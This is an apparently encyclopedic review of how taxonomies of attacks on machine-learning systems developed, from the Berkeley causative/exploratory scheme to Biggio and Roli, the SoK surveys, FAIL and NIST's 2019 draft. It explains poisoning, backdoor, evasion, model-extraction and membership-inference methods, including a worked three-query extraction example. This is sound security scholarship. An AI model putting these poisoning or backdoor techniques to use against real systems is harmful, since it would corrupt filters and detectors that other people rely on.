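The 2010 paper also reviews defences against exploratory attacks, which it divides by whether the attacker probes the filter, a distinction the three axes leave out. If the attacker doesn't probe it, the designer can choose features that are hard to imitate. Anagram, an intrusion detector, examines sequences of several bytes and tests randomly chosen parts of each packet, so an attacker has to make every part look normal. To counter probing, the designer can add randomness to the filter's decisions, withhold feedback or send false feedback.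 Randomness only makes the attacker work harder, and it may cause more errors on ordinary mail.

### How earlier attacks fitted the classes

Barreno and colleagues placed ten works in their table, including their own on SpamBayes. Several concerned worms, which are programs that spread themselves across a network. In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song attacked Polygraph, which learns signatures for worms from samples of their traffic. One of its learning methods produces a list of features and flags traffic only if it contains all of them. The red herring attack on this method is a causative integrity attack. The attacker puts irrelevant features in every worm that Polygraph trains on, then leaves them out of later worms. Polygraph has learned to require those features, so it lets the later worms through.

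The correlated outlier attack targets a different learning method in Polygraph, one similar to naive Bayes. The attacker adds features of normal traffic to the worms, and Polygraph then blocks normal traffic that has those features. Both attacks require only that the attacker's own worms be included in the training data, but they cause opposite errors, so the second attack belongs under availability.

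Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok's allergy attack has the same effect on another system, Autograph. Autograph looks for computers that behave as if infected, such as those scanning the network, and then derives blocking rules from their traffic. The attacker scans the network to attract suspicion, then sends traffic resembling legitimate requests for a particular resource. Autograph then learns to block the legitimate requests.

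The table's exploratory integrity attacks all disguise something harmful as something normal. Kymie Tan, Kevin Killourhy and Roy Maxion attacked stide, an intrusion detector that monitors the requests programs make to the operating system and looks for short sequences of requests that never occur in normal use. They rewrote two known exploits so that their shortest abnormal sequence was longer than the sequences stide examined. If a detector looks at six requests at a time, an exploit with no abnormal sequence shorter than seven will pass. David Wagner and Paolo Soto independently developed similar mimicry attacks on another detector. Prahlad Fogla and Wenke Lee studied how to encrypt attack traffic so that its statistics match those of normal traffic.

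Good-word attacks, which pad spam with words typical of legitimate mail, belong to the same class. Graham-Cumming reports that Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek found that random or common words did not help spam get past a naive Bayes filter, but words more frequent in legitimate mail did. Retraining the filter stopped all their attacks, even when the new training data included the padded messages.

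Such padding can move an attack from one class to another. Graham-Cumming relays a claim by the filter company Postini that legitimate-seeming words first help spam get through and then, once users report it, cause false positives. The padding is an exploratory integrity attack until the filter is retrained on the reported spam, after which it can have the same effect as a dictionary attack, whether or not the spammer intended that.

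Lowd and Meek also contributed a method for reverse engineering a classifier. They observed that a spammer only needs to find the message they most prefer among those the filter accepts, and can do this without reconstructing the whole filter. The attacker in their model knows which features the filter uses, has one message that it blocks and one that it accepts, and can submit others to see the result. They call a type of classifier "ACRE-learnable" (for "adversarial classifier reverse engineering") if the number of queries needed to find the preferred message grows at most polynomially. They proved that linear classifiers have this property, with some minor restrictions, when the attacker's preferences can also be expressed as a linear function. The number of queries gives a measure of an attack's difficulty that its class alone doesn't provide.

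The specificity axis did little to separate these works. Seven of the ten appear in both the targeted and indiscriminate rows, because the same technique can usually serve either purpose. Even the allergy attack, which Barreno and colleagues describe as targeting a particular resource, appears in both.

The exploratory availability class had only one entry, a study of ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which overload a computer with traffic and do not depend on machine learning. The group suspected that attackers would choose these because they were easier. It had also suggested that attackers could slow down filters that process images. Researchers later developed attacks that slow models down, now known as energy-latency attacks. A nearly empty class can therefore point to a possible attack, but it does not show whether anyone would find the attack worthwhile.

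### How much training data an attacker needs

Kearns and Li's theorem in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* appears in all four causative classes. Under the theorem, an attacker can prevent learning once their share of the training data, β, reaches ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the error rate that the learner must stay below on each kind of message. This holds for nearly any useful set of rules, if the learner must succeed with high probability whatever the distribution of messages.

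The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the learner. Suppose the filter has to choose between two rules. Under rule A, newsletters are spam and invoices are legitimate. Rule B reverses this, and the two rules agree on all other mail. If rule A is correct and newsletters make up 10% of spam, 1,000 genuine spam messages will include about 100 newsletters, and the attacker adds 100 invoices labelled as spam. If rule B is correct and invoices make up 10% of spam, the attacker instead adds 100 newsletters labelled as spam.

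In both situations the filter receives 100 newsletters, 100 invoices and 900 other messages labelled as spam. The attacker corrupts the legitimate examples in the same way, so it is impossible to determine which rule is correct, even with unlimited data and computing power. Whichever rule the filter uses, it will misclassify 10% of spam in one of the two situations. The attacker has supplied 100 of 1,100 examples, or 9.1%. In general, the false examples must match the genuine ones in number, so β = (1 − β)ε, which gives the formula.

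A filter can fail even when the attacker controls less than the threshold of 9.1% of its training data. SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail with about 1% contamination. Kearns and Li also showed that, for a finite set of rules, choosing the rule that disagrees least with a large enough training set achieves the target error ε if the contaminated share β is below ε/4. With 1% contamination, a learner with unlimited computing time could therefore get its error down to just over 4%. The comparison is loose because their model assumes that one of the available rules classifies every message correctly, which may not be true of email. Still, it suggests that much of the damage came from the way SpamBayes learns, not just from the attacker's share of the data.

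Some learners tolerate far less corruption. Suppose a learner sees examples of only one class and looks for which of *n* possible features must all be present. Kearns and Li proved that it can tolerate corruption in less than ε/(*n* − 1) of its examples, where ε is the allowed error. With 101 possible features and an allowed error of 10%, the limit is 0.1% of the examples.

The theorem is also less informative about targeted attacks than its place in the table suggests. Its ε is an error rate over all messages of a given kind, so a filter could meet a strict limit and still block the one bid that a focused attack targeted.

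More recent theory distinguishes between two kinds of attacker that the Berkeley taxonomy would both class as "causative". *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares an attacker who can corrupt a random selection of the training examples with one who sees the whole training set and chooses which to corrupt. If an efficient learner must work for every distribution of data, choosing the examples gives the attacker essentially no advantage. If the distribution is fixed, the advantage can be arbitrarily large, assuming a standard conjecture in cryptography. For some problems, an efficient learner can tolerate a certain rate of corruption when the examples are selected at random, but fails at a hundredth of that rate when the attacker chooses them.

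### Did the taxonomy lead to the attacks?

The claim that the taxonomy led to the SpamBayes attacks comes from the group itself. Barreno made it in 2008, and Huang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the attacks, wrote in 2011 that the taxonomy had motivated the attacks. There is no reason to doubt the group's account of how it worked, but other researchers had reached similar ideas without the taxonomy.

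In *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (2004), Stern, Mason and Shepherd described an indiscriminate causative availability attack, though not by that name, two years before the Berkeley group published the first version of its taxonomy. They observed that speakers of a language share a core vocabulary, so they added about 100 words from a list of the 1,000 most common in English to each of 481 spams, in a collection that also had 2,412 legitimate messages. Their precision figures imply that the simpler version of their filter blocked roughly 87 legitimate messages before the attack and 235 after it. The filter also caught slightly more spam than before.

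Stern and colleagues poisoned every spam in the collection, about 17% of all the messages, and thought a real attack would need the cooperation of all the most active spammers. Any spammer who dropped out would get more mail delivered than the others. Nelson and colleagues showed that a much smaller share of messages could be enough if each one contained tens of thousands of words. Neither their paper nor the 2010 paper cites the report by Stern and colleagues, although Graham-Cumming had summarised it in 2006 as an example of his "type II" attacks.

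Newsome and colleagues had also speculated briefly in 2006 about using correlated outlier attacks on spam filters. Barreno acknowledges the similarity but points out that they had not tested the attack on a real system and that some of their assumptions do not hold for SpamBayes. The Berkeley group's contribution was to test the idea on a widely used filter, measure how much the attacker's knowledge mattered, and try defences.

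The group also attacked a detector that looks for unusual volumes of network traffic. Huang and colleagues describe how an attacker can add traffic while the detector is being retrained, so that it later misses a denial-of-service attack. This is a targeted causative integrity attack. When the attacker increased the added traffic by 5% or 15% a week, the detector missed significantly more attacks within a few weeks. Increases of 1% or 2% a week took many weeks to have an effect but were harder to notice.

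These cases show that the classes can describe attacks on quite different systems, but not that researchers who use the classes find more attacks. To test that, someone could give two groups of researchers the same system, give only one group the taxonomy, and compare the attacks each group finds. The Berkeley papers report no such comparison.

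## How did "causative" and "exploratory" become poisoning, evasion and privacy attacks?

In 2018, Biggio and Roli wrote that causative and exploratory attacks were "more commonly known as poisoning and evasion attacks", but the new names do not match the old ones exactly. By then, researchers used "poisoning" for tampering with either training data or a finished model, while the Berkeley definition of a causative attack mentions only training data. "Evasion" covers less than "exploratory" did in 2006, because it leaves out attackers who send inputs to a deployed model to extract confidential information.

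The terms changed partly because a second group of researchers arrived. In 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people barely notice, but enough to make a deep neural network (a classifier built from many layers of simple computing units) give the wrong answer. They had been studying what such networks learn, and had expected that fooling one would take obvious changes to the object or its background. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on the subject in two years. They complain that a growing number of papers date the whole field to 2014, and that researchers were rediscovering results from work on spam and malware.

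The Berkeley group kept the old terms. In print since 2019, its book, which includes *A Framework for Secure Learning*, has one part on causative attacks and another on exploratory attacks.

### Privacy and the attacker's limits in 2011

Huang and colleagues added privacy to the security-violation axis, which raised the number of classes from eight to twelve. In a privacy violation, the attacker obtains confidential information from the learner. An exploratory attacker might probe a released classifier for information about its training data. A causative attacker who supplied some of the training examples might manipulate the learner so that it reveals information about the rest.

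They also described the attacker's abilities in more detail than the axes allow. In their "insertion" model, the attacker adds a limited number of examples but can put anything in them, as a spammer does. In their "alteration" model, the attacker can change any or all of the examples, but only by a limited amount. The alteration model fits the group's network traffic detector, where each data point records the traffic on 54 links during one period. Other people also use the network, so the attacker can add to these figures but cannot make up a whole data point.

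Huang and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge into knowledge of the algorithm, the features and the data. They generally assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, following Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that security should not depend on unrealistic secrecy. For the network detector, they varied the attacker's knowledge of the data. The least informed attacker added traffic at random, the second could see the traffic at one entry point, and the best informed knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic. The second attacker increased average traffic by 10%, which raised the share of denial-of-service attacks that the detector missed from 3.67% to 28%.

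Such limits can determine which classes of attack are realistic. Huang and colleagues thought it would be hard to trick users into labelling spam as legitimate, but easier to get them to label an odd-looking message as spam. They therefore built availability attacks on SpamBayes rather than integrity attacks. Both kinds were possible against the network detector because it trained on unlabelled data.

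### Goal, knowledge and capability

Battista Biggio, Fabio Roli and their colleagues organised these details into a threat model with three parts: the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. They described the model in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, first published in a journal in 2014, and Biggio and Roli later presented another version of it.

The attacker's goal includes the kind of security violation and whether the attack is targeted or indiscriminate, as in the Berkeley scheme. It also includes a new property, error specificity, for classifiers with more than two classes. Biggio's group tested a robot's vision system that recognises 28 kinds of object. An attacker who wants it to mistake laundry detergent for a cup seeks a specific error, while one who would accept any wrong answer seeks a generic error. Other researchers had already begun to call attacks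 that seek a specific error "targeted", so the word could now refer to the choice of input or of wrong answer.

The attacker's knowledge covers what they know about the training data, the features, the algorithm and the parameters, which are the numbers the model has learned. Their capability covers which data they can influence and how much they can change it. For example, someone disguising malware can only make changes that keep the program working.

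Together, the three parts define an optimisation problem:

$$D_c^*\in\arg\max_{D_c'\in\Phi(D_c)}A(D_c',\theta)$$

*D<sub>c</sub>* is the attacker's starting material, Φ(*D<sub>c</sub>*) is the set of changed versions the attacker could produce, θ is what the attacker knows, and *A* measures how well a version serves the attacker's goal. For a spammer, *D<sub>c</sub>* might be a sales pitch for watches, Φ(*D<sub>c</sub>*) would be every rewording that would still sell them, and *A* would be the filter's confidence that the message is legitimate. A designer can solve the problem repeatedly, allowing larger changes each time, and plot the classifier's accuracy against the strength of the attack. A classifier that is more accurate than another on ordinary data may be less accurate under a strong attack.

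Biggio and Roli also summarised the main attacks in a grid that leaves out knowledge and specificity:

| Data the attacker controls | Integrity: errors that leave normal operation intact | Availability: errors that disrupt normal operation | Privacy or confidentiality: queries that reveal secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Evasion (adversarial examples) | – | Model extraction, model inversion |
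| Training data | Poisoning to allow later intrusions, such as backdoors | Poisoning to maximise classification error | – |

Both empty cells can be filled. Barreno and colleagues had suggested overloading a filter with images, which would harm availability through test data, and Huang and colleagues had described privacy attacks through training data.

### Attacks along the pipeline

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a 2016 survey by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, organised attacks around the whole system instead of the learning algorithm alone. In a driverless car, for example, a camera photographs a traffic sign, software converts the photograph into numbers, a model estimates which sign it is, and the car brakes. An attacker could interfere at any of these steps.

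The point of entry affects how hard the attack is. An attacker who can only change the physical sign needs changes that survive being photographed and converted into numbers for the model. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues showed that this is possible when they printed adversarial examples and photographed the printouts, and a classifier still got the photographs wrong. Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed patterns on glasses frames that made a face-recognition model misidentify the wearer. Both are evasion attacks that don't require access to the numbers that go into the model.

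In a revised *SoK* (2018), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues rank attackers at the training stage by what they can do. The weakest can only read training data. Stronger ones can add or alter examples, and the strongest can tamper with the learning algorithm, which the paper calls "logic corruption". An attacker who only reads the data can use it to train a substitute model and test inputs on it in private. This does not influence the original model's training, so an attack at the training stage need not be causative.

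The survey uses "exploratory" in two ways. In the introduction, exploratory attacks make a model produce outputs the attacker chooses, while "oracle attacks" extract the model. The survey's threat model later has a broader definition of exploratory attacks, which includes those that only collect information about the model.

Papernot and colleagues sort attackers' goals into the traditional categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and add privacy. The 2016 version hardly separates confidentiality from privacy. The 2018 version separates them by who distrusts whom. A company that sells predictions may distrust its customers and want to keep its model confidential. A hospital's patients may want their records kept private because they distrust the model's owner or its other users.

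### How integrity and availability changed meaning

The two older security goals had also changed by 2018:

| Work | Integrity violation | Availability violation |
|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues, 2010 | Harmful inputs get through as false negatives | Denial of service, usually through false positives |
| Huang and colleagues, 2011 | Harmful inputs get through as false negatives | In the list of classes, so many errors of both kinds that the system is effectively unusable; in the explanation that follows, blocking harmless inputs as false positives |
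| Biggio and Roli, 2018 | The attacker evades detection without disrupting normal operation | The attacker disrupts normal functions for legitimate users |
| Papernot and colleagues, 2018 | The attacker induces outputs or behaviour of their choice | The attacker keeps legitimate users from meaningful outputs or from features of the system |

The 2011 paper contains both earlier meanings of availability. Its list repeats the broad wording of 2006, and its explanation is close to that of 2010. The two 2018 definitions of integrity broke more clearly with the earlier ones, and neither mentions false negatives. Biggio and Roli's definition depends on whether the system still works normally, and Papernot and colleagues' depends on whether the attacker gets the chosen output. Both can therefore be applied to an attack that makes an animal classifier label a cat as a dog, which violates integrity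 if the classifier still works for everyone else.

Some of the apparent change is only a difference in what counts as "positive". Papernot and colleagues give false positives in face recognition as an example of an integrity violation. A positive result in face recognition is usually a match, so a false positive lets an impostor in. Barreno and colleagues use "positive" to mean "malicious", so they would have called the same error a false negative, which fits the 2010 definition of an integrity violation.

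The definition of availability also stopped depending on error counts. Papernot and colleagues consider availability poorly defined for a model in isolation, because it concerns whether people can use the surrounding system. Their example is an attacker who feeds a driverless car images that make it stop. In the survey's 2016 version, the attack denies service by stopping all traffic on the highway, and in the 2018 version, by preventing the owner from using the car. Because the attacker has chosen the model's output, the attack also meets the survey's definition of an integrity violation.

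*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, which Biggio published with Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov in 2012, shows how a label can depend on the scheme. The attacker copies a training example, gives it the wrong label, and then shifts its features step by step in whichever direction most increases the trained classifier's error on other data. Biggio and Roli write the general problem in two layers:

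$$\max_{D_c'}\;L(D_{\text{val}},w^*)\quad\text{where}\quad w^*\in\arg\min_{w}\;\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{tr}}\cup D_c',w)$$

In the inner problem, which is ordinary training, the learner picks the parameters *w*\* that minimise its training objective 𝓛 on the clean data *D*<sub>tr</sub> and the poisoned examples *D<sub>c</sub>*′. In the outer problem, the attacker picks the poisoned examples that give the resulting classifier the highest loss *L* on a separate clean set, *D*<sub>val</sub>. To cause specific errors, the attacker instead relabels *D*<sub>val</sub> with the desired wrong answers and minimises the loss on it.

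Suppose the error-maximising version of the attack makes a spam filter misclassify 15% of spam and 15% of legitimate mail. Under the 2010 definitions, the missed spam suggests an integrity attack and the blocked legitimate mail suggests an availability attack. Under the list in the 2011 paper, it would be an availability attack if 15% is enough to make the filter unusable. Biggio and Roli classify this kind of attack as an availability attack whether or not the filter remains usable, because it aims to maximise error. Papernot and colleagues discuss the 2012 attack under "Targeting Integrity", on the grounds that poisoning changes the model's decision boundary.

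The survey's heading is hard to reconcile with its own definitions. The attacker raises the overall error rate without choosing any particular output, and the survey elsewhere describes attacks on availability as making a model "inconsistent or unreliable". Someone counting availability attacks by heading would therefore count some papers differently depending on which of the two surveys they used.

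### Backdoors and the two-way split

In 2017, Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg described a backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier. The attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a small mark to the training data and labels them as speed-limit signs. The network can learn to associate the mark with speed-limit signs and still classify ordinary pictures correctly, because they do not contain the mark. After deployment, the attacker puts the mark on a real stop sign, and the network classifies it as a speed-limit sign. Biggio and Roli explain that the mislabelled examples lie far from the rest of the training data, where the learner can adopt the attacker's label.

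A backdoor attack thus has a step in training and a step after deployment. It would be causative in the Berkeley scheme, like the red herring attack on Polygraph, which also had two steps. But that class does not indicate whether the attacker needs access at both stages. An attacker may also plant a backdoor without controlling the victim's training data, by changing a trained model directly and publishing it for others to reuse. Biggio and Roli call all of these "poisoning integrity attacks".

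Other poisoning attacks need access only to training. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) presents one called StingRay. The attacker might want a malware detector to accept one malicious phone app. To do this, the attacker submits harmless apps that share some of the malicious app's features, and other people correctly label them as harmless. A detector trained on these labels becomes more likely to accept the malicious app, which the attacker has not changed.

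When the attacker had full knowledge of a detector for Android apps, StingRay succeeded in half of 1,717 attempts while adding at most 0.5% to the training set. RONI, the Berkeley group's method of rejecting harmful training examples, countered none of the 97 successful attacks on which it finished running. A version of RONI that checked each example's effect on the targeted app countered 15%.

StingRay and the traffic-sign backdoor belong in the same cell of Biggio and Roli's grid. A defender who inspects incoming images for suspicious marks might stop the backdoor, but StingRay leaves no such mark. Suciu and colleagues point out that the method works much the same way in reverse, to make the detector block a competitor's harmless app. Under the 2010 definitions, the reversed attack would be an availability attack instead of an integrity attack.

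### Stealing secrets without causing errors

In model extraction, the attacker reconstructs a model from its answers. Papernot and colleagues describe a method by Florian Tramèr and colleagues that treats each answer as an equation. For logistic regression, a common kind of classifier that returns a probability *p*, the equation is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n+b$$

The attacker chooses the features *x* and observes *p*, which leaves *n* weights and the constant *b* to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has two features. Setting both to zero gives a left-hand side of −1, so *b* is −1. Setting only the first feature to one gives 1, so its weight is 2, and setting only the second to one gives 0.5, so its weight is 1.5. The attacker has the entire model after three queries. The method is much harder to use if the model returns a label without a probability.

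In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, which could reveal, for example, that someone was a patient at a certain clinic. Reza Shokri and colleagues exploited the tendency of a model's confidence to differ between examples it was trained on and new ones. They built several "shadow" models to learn what this difference looks like, then looked for it in the target model's outputs.

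Model inversion aims to recover the data themselves. In a study by Matt Fredrikson and colleagues, an attacker used a model that predicted medicine doses to infer patients' genetic information from their stable doses. Papernot and colleagues question whether the model revealed this information, because the doses and the genes are strongly correlated anyway. In later work, inversion produced an average picture of each class, not an actual training example. The results were convincing for face recognition because each class was a single person.

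In all three kinds of attack, the model may return the correct output for every query, so the 2010 scheme has no class for them. Biggio and Roli add that an attacker may steal a model mainly to prepare to evade it, which makes the privacy attack one step in an integrity attack.

Error rates cannot measure this kind of harm. In 2011, Huang and colleagues turned to differential privacy, a concept due to Cynthia Dwork. In the version that Papernot and colleagues give, a learning procedure *M* that involves some randomness is differentially private if

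$$\Pr[M(T)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(T')\in S]+\delta$$

for any two training sets *T* and *T*′ that differ by at most one record, and for any set *S* of possible results. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, including one person's record can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely. An attacker who sees the result can then learn very little about whether that person was in the data. The guarantee says nothing about how often the model is wrong.

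### What the attacker knows

The Berkeley papers assumed that the attacker knew the learning algorithm, so there was little need to classify attacks by how much the attacker knew. This distinction became more important when researchers found that an attacker could fool a model without knowing its internal details.

In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their strongest attack on a detector of malicious PDF files succeeded with only 0.025% of the files when the detector used a nonlinear classifier, one that does more than add up weighted features. They thought such classifiers might be hard to evade because attackers could not easily work out which features to change. The same year, Biggio, Laskov, Šrndić and others showed how to find those features using the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input moves the classifier's score fastest. Šrndić and Laskov later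 used this method to evade nonlinear PDF detectors.

Computing the gradient normally requires the model's parameters. But the 2013 study showed that an attacker without them could train a substitute model on similar data, use its gradient to create inputs, and probably fool the real classifier with those inputs. Szegedy and colleagues then found that adversarial examples often transfer between neural networks, even those trained on different data.

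Papernot and others later trained substitute models on artificial inputs, labelled by querying the model under attack. Adversarial examples made with these substitutes caused errors more than 84% of the time on a model hosted by MetaMind, and 96% of the time on one hosted by Amazon. Papernot and colleagues suggest two reasons why examples made for one model also fool another. Each model makes mistakes over a large and varied range of inputs, so the ranges for two models are likely to overlap. Two good models for the same task also probably draw similar boundaries between the classes.

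Transfer also undermined defences that hide the gradient. Defensive distillation, one such defence, trains a network so that small changes to an input hardly affect its output. The attacker then can't use the network's gradient to work out how to change the input. But the attacker can use the gradient of an undefended substitute to make adversarial examples, and these often fool the defended network too.

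Biggio and Roli define the levels of knowledge by what the attacker has to replace with a substitute or an estimate:

| Level | Training data | Features | Algorithm | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Known | Known | Known | Known |
| Gray-box, substitute data | Substitute | Known | Known | Estimated |
| Gray-box, substitute algorithm | Substitute | Known | Substitute | Estimated |
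| Black-box | Substitute | Partly known | Substitute | Estimated |

Even a black-box attacker knows something about the model. Anyone attacking a model that tells animals apart knows it was trained on pictures of animals. To evade a malware detector that watches programs run, an attacker has to know that adding code that never runs won't help.

Other researchers defined white-box and black-box attacks differently. Papernot and colleagues described a white-box attacker as having "some information about the model or its original training data", which would include many of Biggio and Roli's gray-box attackers. Suciu and colleagues found that the meaning of "black-box" also varied between papers. The attacker knew every feature the model used in one paper, but only the raw data in another.

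### Partial knowledge in the FAIL model

Suciu and colleagues considered these labels too rigid for real systems. A commercial malware detector may use a published algorithm, private training data, some features that anyone can work out and others that the company keeps secret. They proposed describing an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL:

- **Features:** which features the attacker knows.
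- **Algorithm:** how much the attacker knows about the learning algorithm.
- **Instances:** which training examples the attacker has.
- **Leverage:** which features the attacker can change.

An earlier attacker model covered features, training set and classifier. Suciu and colleagues added leverage and applied the expanded model to poisoning as well as evasion. They also looked for unstated assumptions in published work by checking whether each paper specified and tested the attacker's limits along each dimension. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, for example, clearly stated what the attacker in their well-known evasion attack knew about the target model but did not discuss the features.

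They then tested an existing evasion attack on a classifier of handwritten digits, weakening the attacker in one respect at a time. Each row gives the results of 100 attempts:

| Attacker's limitation | Success on the attacker's own model | Success on the real model |
|---|---|---|
| None (white-box) | 80% | 80% |
| Does not know 32% of the features | 67% | 3% |
| Uses a network with one layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
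| Uses a network with narrower layers | 82% | 20% |
| Has only 70% of the training data | 93% | 18% |
| Can change only 18% of the image | 80% | 4% |
| Can change only 41% of the image | 80% | 34% |
| Can change only 62% of the image | 80% | 80% |

Most of the weakened attackers would have badly overestimated their chances, because the attack still worked well on their own models. The results conflict with earlier work by Papernot and others, in which over 80% of adversarial examples transferred. Suciu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the earlier attackers expanded their training data, which made their substitute model unusually close to the real one. The goals may also have differed, and causing any error is easier than getting a digit classified as a particular wrong one.

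Secrecy protected the Android malware detector but not a classifier of small photographs. When Suciu and colleagues hid 40% of the detector's features from the attacker, StingRay's success rate fell from 50% to 12%, and when they hid 80%, it fell to 3%. Hiding 66% of the photo classifier's features made no real difference (71%, compared with 70% for a white-box attacker). Limiting which features the attacker could change reduced success against the malware detector to as low as 32%, but on the photographs the rate stayed at 70% or rose to as much as 78%. Suciu and colleagues think smaller changes to the photographs did less damage to the rest of the classifier, which made the attack easier to hide.

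## How did NIST turn the research literature into a common vocabulary between 2019 and 2023?

By 2019, researchers were using terms such as "targeted" and "integrity violation" in different senses. NIST, which produces the cybersecurity standards for US federal civilian agencies, tried to standardise them. Tabassi and colleagues released a first draft, NISTIR 8269, on 30 October 2019. NIST replaced it on 8 March 2023 with a new text by other authors.

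### A taxonomy compiled from surveys

Elham Tabassi of NIST and four co-authors from MITRE used keyword searches to find surveys of the field, reviewed more than a dozen, and kept the themes and terms that seemed most common. They relied mainly on five surveys from 2018, including those by Biggio and Roli and by Papernot and colleagues. They also drew on eight other works, including the Berkeley papers of 2006, 2010 and 2011. They noticed that the surveys overlapped and often cited the same work, so a term's popularity in them is weak evidence that researchers in general had settled on it.

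The glossary has 104 entries. Where definitions differed, Tabassi and colleagues favoured those that were recent, general and widely used. They meant to leave out named algorithms but included several, such as the Fast Gradient Sign Method, a quick way to compute an adversarial change to an image.

They took the structure from NIST's general guide to risk assessment, which tells organisations to identify threats, vulnerabilities, the harm that could result and its likelihood. The first three became the branches of the taxonomy:

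| Branch | Main divisions |
|---|---|
| Attacks | The target (the physical world around sensors and outputs, the digital data, or the model); the technique, in training or in testing; the attacker's knowledge (black-box, gray-box or white-box) |
| Defences | Against attacks in training, such as encrypting data or removing harmful examples; against attacks in testing, such as training on adversarial examples or differential privacy |
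| Consequences | Violations of integrity, availability or confidentiality, with privacy violations as one kind of confidentiality violation |

They did not try to estimate likelihood, because they expected risk to depend heavily on how an organisation uses the model.

The third branch was new, since earlier schemes had treated the harm as part of what the attacker wanted. Tabassi and colleagues separated the two because the harm also depends on the defences and may differ from what the attacker intended. For example, someone who sends padded spam only wants it delivered, but a filter that retrains on it may also start to block real mail. A defence that keeps the spam out of the training data would prevent that blocking but not the delivery.

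The glossary undoes some of this separation. In their discussion of consequences, Tabassi and colleagues count any misclassification, or even a drop in the model's confidence, as an integrity violation. In the glossary, they use Papernot and colleagues' definition, which requires the attacker to induce an output "of the adversary's choosing". Suppose an attacker wants a car to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, but the car reads it as a yield sign. This is an integrity violation under the first definition but not the second.

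### How NIST linked the old terms to the new

The 2019 draft connects the Berkeley terms with the newer ones. Tabassi and colleagues write of "Poisoning, also known as Causative Attacks", and the glossary entry for "causative attack" refers the reader to "poisoning attack". They use "exploratory attacks" as another name for all attacks in the testing phase, which they divide into evasion and oracle attacks. In an oracle attack, the attacker submits inputs and uses the answers to learn about the model or its training data. Model extraction, model inversion and membership inference are all oracle attacks.

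| Berkeley term, as defined in 2010 | Equivalent in the 2019 draft | What the new term adds |
|---|---|---|
| Causative: influences learning through training data | Poisoning | Tampering with the learning algorithm or the model itself |
| Exploratory: exploits the mistakes of a trained classifier | Evasion and oracle attacks | Extracting information without causing any errors |

"Exploratory" thus regained part of its 2006 meaning, which had included discovering information about the learner.

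Some attacks do not fit this translation. Tabassi and colleagues list data access attacks under training, although the attacker only reads the training data, so these attacks are not causative. Their glossary treats "causative" and "poisoning" as synonyms, but it defines poisoning as an attempt to increase misclassification, which excludes the causative privacy attacks described by Huang and colleagues.

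### One model at a door and in a shop

In January 2020, April Galyardt, Jonathan Spring and Nathan VanHoudnos of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute responded to the draft. Their *Comments on NIST IR 8269* argues that a model is secure or insecure only relative to a security policy, which states what a system has to protect.

Their example is a model that counts the people in each video frame and can save a small picture whenever it counts someone. The model provides extra security at a door where the policy is that people may enter only if they present a badge and type in a PIN, and the saved pictures help with audits.

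A pharmacy chain uses the same model to count the customers waiting in line, which helps it plan staffing. Anyone may enter the shop. Under its policy, only authorised people may see the count and the system must protect customers' identities, so the picture-saving feature has to stay off.

Suppose the model tends to miss people in winter hats:

| Event | At the door | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
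| The model misses someone in an ordinary winter hat | Security violation: the person can follow someone with a badge through the door | Wrong count, which may make shops in cold and warm regions hard to compare, but no security violation |
| The model misses someone in a hat designed to fool it | Security violation, for the same reason | Wrong count, but no security violation |
| The model saves pictures | No violation, and useful for audits | Security violation: the pictures can reveal who the customers are |

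For SEI, the wearer's intentions do not determine whether an outcome is a security violation. The 2019 draft, by contrast, would in both places classify wearing the specially designed hat as an evasion attack and the resulting error as an integrity violation. The draft lists no technique that covers turning on the picture-saving feature, because the attacker changes a setting rather than the training data, the model or its inputs.

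The example supports NIST's decision to separate consequences from attacks, and shows that consequences depend on the policy as well as on the defences. It is a weaker argument against naming techniques without reference to a policy, since researchers who find a way to fool a model cannot know everywhere it will be used. Whether the specially designed hat violates the shop's policy also depends on how SEI wrote that policy. If the chain had required accurate counts, perhaps because a competitor might want to disrupt its staffing, the hat would violate the policy there too.

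### Gaps in the 2019 draft

SEI's second objection is that a deployed system can be attacked in more places than the research literature covers. Its diagram of such a system shows six sets of data: the raw data, the training data, a test set for the model, a test set for the software built around it, the operational data, and the benchmark data that operators use to check that the system still works.

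An attacker could corrupt the benchmark data without touching the model. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 benchmark images right. If the attacker changes the labels on 100 of those 950, the measured accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, and the owner may pay to retrain a model that works well. Conversely, if the model's accuracy has deteriorated to 85%, the attacker can relabel 100 of its 150 errors to match its answers, and the owner will see 95% and continue to trust it.

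SEI says that the draft has no label for the second attack and that its label for the first would be "confidence reduction". That label seems wrong, because Tabassi and colleagues use it for lowering the model's confidence in a prediction, such as the probability it gives to "stop sign", whereas the attack on the benchmark lowers the owner's confidence in the model. SEI also mentions attacks on sensors, data processing and monitoring tools. The draft includes sensors among its targets but does not mention monitoring tools.

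SEI's third objection concerns definitions that assume the model is a classifier. The draft defines an indiscriminate attack as one that aims to cause misclassification of any sample. This doesn't cover attacks that make a regression model inaccurate on every input or make a clustering model group unlabelled data badly, because neither model has correct classes. SEI accepts that most research was on classifiers and considers some of the resulting distinctions precise and useful, such as the one between error-generic and error-specific attacks. It wants NIST to state which definitions apply to which systems, because readers might otherwise underestimate the risks to systems that researchers have studied less.

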